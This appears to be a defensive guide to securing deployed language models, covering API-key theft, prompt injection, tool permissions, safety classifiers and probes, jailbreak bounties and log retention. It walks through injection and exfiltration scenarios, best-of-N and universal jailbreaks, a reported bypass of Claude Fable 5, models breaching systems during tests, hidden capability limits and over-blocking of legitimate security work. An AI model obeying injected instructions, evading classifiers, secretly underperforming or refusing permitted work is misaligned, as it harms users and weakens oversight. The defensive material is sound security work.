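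Thieves already exploit weaknesses in baselines. One attacker in Google's research created accounts inside the victim's cloud, used each one briefly and deleted it, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. Such accounts have no history to compare their activity with. The deployer can instead monitor total usage across the organisation and raise an alert whenever somebody creates an account with access to models. A thief who works from the owner's server may be harder still to detect, because the network address doesn't change.

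Other alerts look for the way thieves test keys and need no baseline. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, found that tools for collecting stolen credentials first checked who owned the credentials, then listed the available models and tried several. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes a rule that raises an alert when a long-term key lists the models and then calls one within 15 minutes. Most established services have no reason to do this, since their developers have already chosen a model. McCloskey warns that thieves use both of Bedrock's main types of request for calling a model, so a rule that covers only one will miss some thieves.

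The deployer can also leave fake credentials, like those hrbrmstr used, in its own code and servers. Nobody has an honest reason to use them, so an alarm triggered by their use is strong evidence that an intruder has been there.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

These controls are all designed to stop an outsider with a stolen key, but a manipulated model is already inside the system and may have legitimate access to everything the attacker wants. No developer can guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions, so the deployer has to decide in advance what the model can access when it follows one.

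The simplest protection is to keep passwords and other secrets out of the model's prompt. A model can look up an order without having the password to the order database. It proposes the tool call, and the shop's software adds the password when it carries out the call. An attacker who gets the model to reveal its entire prompt therefore won't find the password there.

Agents that run commands need more care because they can read files and settings on the machine where they work. GTG-50020's victim had a testing system that processed outside material and also held production keys. The victim could have run the tests in a container without keys and sent model requests through a small separate program that added the key outside the container. An attacker who took control of the tests could still have used the model while they ran, but could not have stolen the key. A separate testing key with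 a low spending cap would have limited that use too.

The deployer should also stop the agent from getting credentials from the cloud provider. Servers on AWS can get temporary credentials from an internal address, which is how the attacker in the September 2025 case obtained them. AWS recommends a setting that keeps the reply on the server itself, so a program in a container can't receive it.

### Separating untrusted text from powerful tools

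Simon Willison, the programmer who quoted Schneier on AI agents, calls the most dangerous combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An assistant that reads incoming email, searches the company's files and can send messages has all three. An attacker could email it instructions to find a contract and send it back. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft.

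Deployers can often split the work between a model that reads untrusted text and a model that can propose actions. Suppose a shop uses models to handle emailed complaints. The first model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only an order number and a category from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "late". Ordinary software checks that the order exists and belongs to the sender, then passes those two fields to a second model that can propose a refund. An injected sentence could still make the first model choose the wrong category, but that sentence would not reach the second model. If the first model passed on a written summary instead, the summary could carry the attacker's instructions to the second model.

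Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, tested a stricter version of this idea called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, without tools, reads untrusted text and extracts details such as an address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against written rules.

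For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting. Text hidden in the meeting notes can't add a step to the program, because the program already exists when the second model reads the notes. The text might still trick the second model into returning the attacker's email address instead of Bob's. In that case, the software could refuse to send the document because a rule allows only people who already have access to receive it.

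CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging jobs, with guarantees that its rules would hold. An agent without this protection completed 84%, so CaMeL completed one-twelfth fewer tasks. That loss seems acceptable for an assistant that can move money, but perhaps not for one that only drafts replies.

The overhead in a real product could be higher or lower than in the test. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better programs. Somebody also has to write the rules, and the guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. CaMeL is less suited to tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text. It can plan "send Bob the document" before reading anything, but it can't easily plan "do whatever this email asks".

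### Permissions for each tool

Even when the work is split, a model that has read a customer's message has to use some tools. The deployer can limit each of these in code. The table shows such limits for the shop assistant, with invented amounts.

| Tool | Limit in code | Who approves | Worst likely result of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Only orders of the logged-in customer | Nobody | The assistant gives the customer wrong information about their own order |
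| Give a refund | One per order, and $50 per customer per month | A member of staff, above the limit | An undeserved refund of up to $50 |
| Change a delivery address | Only before dispatch | The customer, through a message to their registered phone | The customer receives a confusing message |
| Send an email | Fixed templates, only to the customer's registered address | Nobody | The right customer receives an unwanted email |
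| Close an account | No tool; the assistant gives a link to the account page | The customer | None |

The first limit works only if the software takes the customer's identity from the login. If the model supplies the customer number, an attacker can ask it to supply another customer's. For the same reason, the assistant's database account should be able to read only the order records it needs.

Refunds need both a limit per order and a monthly total per customer. Without the monthly total, a customer with twenty orders could get $50 back on each and receive $1,000. With a total of $50, a customer can take at most $50 a month, however persuasive the messages are. The shop can then decide whether it can afford that loss, which is much easier than estimating how often someone will manipulate the model.

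An internal coding agent needs different limits. It might be allowed to read the project's code and save changes to a separate copy, but a developer has to approve those changes before they reach the live product. It shouldn't be able to approve its own changes, edit its own permissions or alter the automated tests that check its work. With these restrictions, developers spend some time reviewing changes that the agent could otherwise have released by itself.

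### Restricting outgoing connections

An attacker who gets an agent to read a secret still has to get the secret out. The usual controls on email and file uploads are not enough to prevent this, because an agent can also put stolen data in the address of a web page it opens, in a comment on a public code project, or in the address of an image that the user's browser loads when it displays the answer.

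The safest arrangement is to block all outgoing connections except those to destinations the job needs. A coding agent might need the company's code store and one public library of software packages. The network, rather than the agent's prompt, should enforce these limits. The four incidents in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems during security tests happened because the testers wrongly believed such a barrier was in place. A deployer should therefore try to connect to a forbidden address from inside the agent's environment before the agent starts work, and repeat the test after any change to the network.

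Data can still leak through a destination the agent is allowed to reach. For example, if the agent can use a public code service, a thief with an account there could get it to post the data on that service. The deployer can reduce this risk by letting the agent read from a service but not write to it, or write only to the company's own projects.

This control clearly makes a product less useful. A research assistant that may visit only twenty approved websites will miss much relevant material. For such a product, it makes more sense to allow the open web and keep private files out of reach. If users need both, the deployer can run two separate sessions and let a person decide what to carry from one to the other.

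### Approval and records

A person should approve any action that can't be undone, such as paying a supplier, deleting a database or sending a confidential file. The software should take the details it shows that person, such as the recipient, the amount and the file, directly from the proposed tool call, because a manipulated model could describe a payment to a criminal as a routine invoice. The approval should apply only to that exact action. If the model changes the account number afterwards, it needs a new approval.

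Asking a person for approval too often defeats the purpose. Suppose a shop handles 400 refunds a day and each takes a member of staff a minute to check. Checking them all would take nearly seven hours, and by the afternoon the person would probably be approving them without reading. If only the 5% above the limit for automatic approval need checking, the work takes 20 minutes. Honest customers with large refunds still have to wait, but the person has time to look at each order and notice when something is wrong.

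Where possible, the deployer can make an action reversible instead. The software could hold a payment for an hour, move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for thirty days, or save an email as a draft. These measures don't slow the agent much, and they give somebody time to notice a mistake, whether or not an attacker caused it.

The software should record every tool call, including the ones it refused. A useful record contains the action and its details, the user the agent was working for, the outside text the agent had just read, and the name of anyone who approved the action. An investigator can then tell whether an unusual refund began with a customer's request or with a sentence hidden in an email. The agent must not be able to change the records, because an attacker who controls it could otherwise delete the evidence.

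A single refused call could be a mistake by the model, but ten in one conversation are a good reason to pause the session while a person reads it.

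## Screening requests and answers as they happen

Limits on tools don't help when the text of an answer is enough to cause harm, as when someone asks a model for working malware or for help with a chemical weapon. Providers therefore also check each request and the answer to it, and can stop the answer if it looks dangerous. These checks miss harm that a provider can find only by comparing many requests and accounts.

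### Refusals, classifiers and probes

| Layer | What it covers | When it can act | Added delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The whole prompt and the answer so far | While the model writes | Almost none |
| Input classifier | The prompt | Before the answer starts | A short wait, and the cost of running another model on the prompt |
| Output classifier | The answer so far | At any point in the answer | A cost that grows with the answer, and a wait if the software holds text back for checking |
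| Probe | The model's internal activity | At any point in the exchange | Almost none |

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. The model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to decline, but it is also the system the attacker is trying to manipulate. Adding a separate classifier gives the attacker a second system to get past.

An input classifier can stop a request before the provider spends money on answering it, but it has to predict from the question how dangerous the answer would be. An output classifier checks the actual answer, but most chat products stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. If the classifier flags an answer at the 300th token, the user has already read most of the first 299. The software can hold back a few sentences at a time for checking, but the product then feels slower.

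A probe is a simple formula that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates as it processes each token, to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The model calculates these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Only the organisation that runs the model can read its activations, so a deployer can't add its own probe to a model that another organisation hosts.

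### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The rules permitted explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers had a model without safety training write both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. They expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks, then used it to train an input classifier and an output classifier. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

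Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype screening system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

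The researchers traced one report's apparent success to a software error. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but the system went on sending up to 128 more tokens. A deployer that adds its own output check should therefore test that the stream stops when the check flags an answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for public use, so the researchers trained a more practical version and tested it automatically. The classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts the model refused from 14% to more than 95%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. These are good results, but the human testing was of the prototype, while the acceptable refusal rate is from the later version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty had produced one universal jailbreak.

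### The 2026 successor

The original design checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss answers that look harmful only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question as the model writes. The new classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute.

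A cascade reduces the computation needed for screening. A lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to another check, so the provider can make that stage very sensitive without annoying users.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe. Its score at token *t* is

z(t) = w · a(t) + b,

where a(t) is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A higher score means that harm is more likely. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

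Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not get an answer flagged. They also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. If an answer turns dangerous in its third paragraph, the first two are harmless, but ordinary training would have trained the probe to give them high scores too.

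If the probe's score passes a threshold, the larger classifier scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that would mean about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

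Human testers tried to get this system and three others to answer eight forbidden questions. The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
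| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence is strongest for the reduction in computing. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7%. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 2025 design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in the newer comparison, so the new design may have cut refusals by only about a third.

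The gain in robustness is harder to judge because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the 2025 design. That comparison is better evidence of a gain, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

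Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty without a winner may therefore only mean that the best attackers didn't take part.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of advanced science questions, but it scored 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks. But the large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests to Cunningham and colleagues that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

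### What outside testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, has broken the safeguards of every system it has examined, according to Computer Weekly's account of its December 2025 report. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, May 2026) reported that the institute's team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

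These tests also help developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how one finding by government testers led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside bug bounty before Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In another company's test, the model complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when testers added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough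 that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

Within days of the release, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. CyberScoop reports that the US government imposed export controls, fearing that foreign adversaries could also bypass the safeguards. Anthropic then suspended the model for all users.

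Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Comparison with weaker models is useful for assessing any reported jailbreak, since an attacker gains little from bypassing one model's safeguards to get something another model provides without a jailbreak.

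### Choosing a threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the system acts. In a hypothetical example, a deployer has 100,000 requests in which investigators have found 100 cases of abuse.

| Classifier's score | Honest requests | Abusive requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 400 | 15 |
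| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2,000 | 7 |
| Below 0.2 | 97,400 | 3 |

The deployer could block every request that reaches one of four thresholds.

| Block at or above | Abuse caught | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 20 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 100 | 57% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 500 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 2,500 | 96% |

Each reduction in the blocking threshold catches less additional abuse and blocks additional honest requests. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 blocks about 3 additional honest requests for each additional abusive one. Going from 0.6 to 0.4 blocks about 27, and going from 0.4 to 0.2 blocks about 286.

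A lower threshold is therefore worthwhile only if missing one case of abuse is worse than blocking that many honest requests. For a shop that wants to keep insults out of its chat, 0.6 is probably low enough. A provider that wants to prevent biological weapons could reasonably choose 0.2 or lower, even though almost everything it blocked would be harmless.

When abuse is rarer, honest requests make up a larger share of what the same classifier blocks. If only 10 of the 100,000 requests were abusive, a threshold of 0.4 would catch about 9 of them and still block about 500 honest ones. A deployer should therefore choose its threshold using its own traffic, since a vendor's test set may contain far more abuse.

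A cascade gives better results than any single threshold. Suppose the deployer blocks every request scoring 0.8 or above and sends the 520 requests between 0.4 and 0.8 to a second check. If that check catches 90% of the abusive requests it receives and blocks 5% of the legitimate ones, the cascade catches 86 abusive requests and blocks 44 legitimate ones in total. A single threshold of 0.4 would catch 90 abusive requests but block 500 legitimate ones.

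Anthropic deliberately set the blocking threshold for Fable 5 so low that some probably harmless requests are blocked. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is unlikely to be dangerous.

A better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives, whereas moving a threshold always reduces one by increasing the other. When Anthropic reduced Fable's biology interventions in August, it consulted experts, described harmless uses in much more detail in the classifier's rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

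### What to do with a flagged request

Blocking is the safest response and the easiest to explain to users. But attackers who see a refusal know they have reached the boundary, and can reword the request and try again. Blocking makes most sense when a single answer could do serious harm.

A provider can delay the answer while it runs a slower check, as OpenAI does with some suspicious users. The delay may be a minor inconvenience for an honest user whose request passes, but it would be annoying in a voice assistant or a coding tool that makes hundreds of requests an hour.

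For less serious or less certain cases, the system can let the request through and record the flag. This doesn't prevent harm from that answer, but it gives investigators evidence and doesn't interrupt honest users. Repeated flags can later count against the account. Recording flags without blocking requests is also a good way to test a new filter.

The provider can also answer with a less capable model. The user still gets some help, and an attacker doesn't get the abilities that made the stronger model dangerous. The weaker model must be safe enough to answer, so it needs safeguards too.

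The provider should tell the user which response it has chosen. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over limits on AI development that it had at first hidden from Fable's users. The company gave up the secrecy a day after releasing the model. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to adapt, but honest users then get worse answers with no reason to doubt them.

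### Fable's fallback to a weaker model

In Anthropic's own apps, a conversation with Fable switches to an Opus model by default after a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user gets a notice, a label shows which model answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead. As of November, Opus 4.8 handled blocked security requests and Opus 5 handled blocked biology requests.

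The launch figure of under 5% is a share of sessions, not requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of a block, a session of 50 independent requests would have about a 4.9% chance of at least one. The launch figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that the 2026 classifiers flagged, both for this reason and because Fable's classifiers cover many more topics.

Security researchers complained almost at once. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking Fable to write secure code was enough to trigger the switch, and he suspected that the system reacted to keywords. Anthropic's classifiers are trained models, but with a large safety margin they could easily look like a keyword list to the person they block.

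Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* makes a broader objection. Katie Moussouris, its founder, argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign models or ones with downloadable weights. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the Amazon results supports part of this argument. But defenders can use those models too, so the restrictions hurt them most on tasks that only Fable or Mythos can do, which are also the tasks where attackers would gain most from unrestricted access.

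*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the model's system card on the forum LessWrong, defends the arrangement by arguing that Anthropic would not have released Mythos to everyone, so users would otherwise have got Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is persuasive for most users, but less so for a security engineer, whose requests may go to Opus so often that Fable offers little benefit.

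Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research.

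Fallback causes some less obvious problems for deployers:

- It isn't automatic for software that connects to Fable directly. Unless the developer sets it up, a blocked request returns the code 200, which normally means success, with a separate field giving the reason the answer stopped. Software that checks only for error codes could show the customer an empty or unfinished answer.
- The classifiers also check files, web pages and search results that the model reads. A customer can therefore trigger a block without typing anything suspicious, and an attacker might be able to interrupt an agent by planting such text where it will read it.
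- Some blocked requests still cost money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers stop before any answer, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for security requests blocked at that point.
- Test results may mix two models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus. A deployer should record which model gave each answer.

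### Filters that a deployer can configure

A provider's classifiers mainly cover dangers that matter to every customer. Deployers can add filters suited to their own products, and the large providers offer several ready-made ones.

| Service | What its scores measure | What the deployer can set |
|---|---|---|
| Azure content filters | How severe the content is: safe, low, medium or high | Separate thresholds for prompts and answers on hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, plus checks for jailbreaks and injected instructions |
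| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | How confident the filter is that the content is harmful | Filter strength for each category, forbidden topics and words, and whether to block or mask personal data |
| OpenAI's moderation service | A score from 0 to 1 for each category of harmful text or images | Everything, because the service returns scores and the deployer's software decides what to do |

Severity and confidence are easy to confuse. A message that clearly contains a mild insult would get a high confidence score but a low severity score. Azure's filters use severity and Bedrock's use confidence, so a deployer that moves from Azure to Bedrock can't copy its settings and expect the same results.

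Azure's filters block content of medium severity or above by default. Customers can make them stricter but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off. A law firm whose search tool has to summarise assault cases might need a higher threshold for violence, while a homework helper for children would need a lower one.

Bedrock lets a deployer describe a forbidden topic, such as investment advice, in ordinary language. It can also check text from models that run elsewhere, so a company using several providers can apply the same rules to all of them. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI warns that the scores can shift when it updates the underlying model. A deployer that has chosen its own thresholds needs to recheck them after each update.

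Azure and Bedrock both let the deployer choose how to filter a streamed answer. The software can hold back each portion until the filter has checked it, or show the text immediately while the check runs. Showing it immediately feels faster, but the customer may read some harmful text before the filter stops the stream, so the delay is worthwhile in a children's product.

None of these filters includes the deployer's own business rules. The dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1 needed a rule in its own software that compared any offer with the price list.

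A deployer can start by running a new filter for a week or two without blocking anything. Staff then read a sample of the flagged exchanges and a smaller sample of the others, mark which were abusive, and build a table like the invented one above. The samples should include every language customers use, because a filter that works well in English may miss abuse or block honest messages in another language.

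The deployer also has to decide what happens when the filter fails or takes too long. A shop could reasonably let delivery questions through unchecked for a few minutes and record that it did so. An assistant that discusses medicines with patients should stop answering until the filter works again.

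## Keeping records: what to log, for how long and who may read it

A filter checks an exchange once, as it happens. If a shop discovers three weeks later that its assistant gave undeserved refunds, staff can reconstruct events only from the records the software made at the time. As the deployer, the shop has to keep most of those records itself, because the provider doesn't know who the shop's customers are or what its refund system did.

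### What each field is for

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time | The order of events, and whether anyone was at work |
| Pseudonymous user (a code in place of a name) | Whether one person made several requests |
| Key | Which service sent the request, and which key to cancel |
| Model | Which model and version answered, including after a fallback |
| Token counts | Whether somebody sent or collected an unusual amount of text |
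| Network address | Whether the request came from a familiar place |
| Tool calls | What the model tried to do, and whether the software allowed it |
| Filter results | Whether any check raised a warning, and how high the score was |
| Text, or a hash of it | What the user and the model wrote, or whether the same text appeared elsewhere |

Suppose the shop finds 40 undeserved refunds from one night. The tool calls give the order numbers and amounts. The user codes show 40 different accounts, which could belong to unconnected customers, but 38 of them used the same network address and all 40 sent an identical opening message. The text of that message shows how it manipulated the model, and the filter results show that no check flagged it. If the shop had logged only times and token counts, it would have seen nothing unusual about that night.

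The key field should hold a label such as "customer assistant", never the key itself, because keys could be stolen from the log. Each record also needs a conversation number and the request number that the provider returns, so that both companies can find the same request. The shop's standing instructions rarely change, so the log can store their version number instead of the full text.

### Text, hashes and pseudonyms

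Privacy is a better reason than storage costs to leave the text out of logs, because customers type addresses, medical details and sometimes passwords into chat windows. Storage costs are seldom a good reason. If a shop handles 20,000 chat requests a day, each with 3,000 tokens of about four characters, the text takes up 240 megabytes a day, or 7.2 gigabytes in 30 days, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

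A hash scrambles a text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. The shop can therefore use hashes to count identical messages, or to confirm that a message a customer shows it is the one the customer sent. But changing one comma produces a completely different code, so hashes can't be used to find reworded copies. An investigator also can't work out from a hash what the assistant promised. A sensible compromise is to keep the text for a short period and the hash for longer.

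If the shop makes pseudonymous user codes by applying an ordinary hash to email addresses, a thief who has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. A laptop can do this for a million addresses in about a second. The shop should instead use a keyed hash, which mixes a secret number into the calculation, and store that number separately from the log. It can then give OpenAI the same user code as the user's safety identifier. The same precaution protects hashes of short messages, because short messages are also easy to guess.

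### How long to keep records

How long to keep logs depends mainly on how long abuse goes unnoticed. If a theft began before the oldest entry in the log, the records of its first days are gone by the time somebody notices it. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's key for three weeks. A 30-day log would have covered the whole period, but a seven-day log would have lost the first two weeks, including the thieves' first request, which is often the best clue to how they got the key.

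A reasonable starting point is to keep text for 30 days and the other fields for a year, unless the law or a contract requires otherwise. The longer period still carries privacy risk, since European law generally treats network addresses and pseudonymous codes as personal data.

Logs should be deleted automatically, but staff need a way to exempt the records of an open investigation, with a named person responsible and a date for reviewing the exemption. Copies are the usual problem, because log text tends to end up in backups, error-tracking tools and spreadsheets. A shop that keeps its AI assistant's logs for 30 days can test deletion by sending the assistant a message with an unusual made-up word and searching every system for that word on day 31.

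### Who can read them, and what a thief would get

Large providers restrict who can read stored prompts, and deployers can copy some of their methods. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which sets rules for its most capable models, says that by default no employee can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. At Microsoft, authorised employees who review prompts need a manager's approval for temporary access and must use a specially secured computer.

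A shop could let its support team see every field except the text. Two named people could open the text, giving a case number each time, and somebody else could check each month what they had opened.

These limits matter because the log is a tempting target. An attacker who manipulates the assistant may get one customer's records, but an attacker who copies the log gets everything that thousands of customers typed. The shop can reduce the damage in several ways:

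- Software can remove card numbers, passwords and API keys before it writes the record. It will miss less regular details, such as a customer's account of an illness.
- The assistant's software can have permission to add records but not to read or delete them.
- The log can sit in a separate cloud account with its own encryption keys, so that a break-in at the shop's website doesn't expose it.
- Automatic deletion means that a thief gets a month of conversations instead of several years' worth.

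The log also contains whatever attackers wrote. If a security team asks a model to summarise suspicious conversations, an injected instruction in one of them could affect the summary or make the model take actions the team didn't request. The model that reads the log should therefore have no tools and no way to send anything out.

### Why Anthropic began keeping prompts for 30 days

Providers also keep records, and during 2026 they disagreed about how much of a business customer's text they need to keep. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had used hosted models under zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, the provider's classifiers still check each request, but the provider then discards the text, so it can't compare today's request with last week's.

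On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its newest and most capable models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It calls them "Covered Models" and keeps their prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The change affected organisations that had ZDR, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording the same request, often hundreds of times, until the model complies with one version. Any one variation may look like a clumsy question, even though 300 in an hour are obviously an attack. Anthropic also named espionage and data-extortion campaigns, and later added the theft of customers' credentials, since a thief's requests often look normal one at a time.

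Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data-logging rule would be unpopular and could seriously hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customers who objected generally accepted the security argument but did not want Anthropic to hold the data. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Other rules limit who may see legally privileged documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. The objecting firms already had staff with the necessary training and clearance, and wanted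 them to do any reviewing.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI responded on 19 August by previewing a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, then in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

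*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, explains how PSP works with zero data retention. When a safety classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index showing where each record is, but no copy of the text. If the customer also manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open the record.

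Automated systems then look for patterns across the stored exchanges. If they find one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it using its own records. The customer can show OpenAI the relevant text, for example to appeal against a decision.

OpenAI began to roll out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September. By early November, OpenAI listed it among its standard data controls, with a setup guide and a technical white paper. The same rules give OpenAI two ways to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after written notice:

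- Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps the content on its own systems in encrypted form, and its staff can't review it unless the law requires them to. An appendix to the white paper covers this arrangement.
- Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

A customer with ZDR today therefore can't assume that it will have the same terms for every future model.

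### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including all the US banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these large buyers were self-selected, so their approval doesn't show what smaller customers need.

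EFS can store prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs these checks and the data stays in its environment.

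When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that the customer's security team can collect from its storage or load into its usual alert software. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations. The customer's staff have to look up the text themselves.

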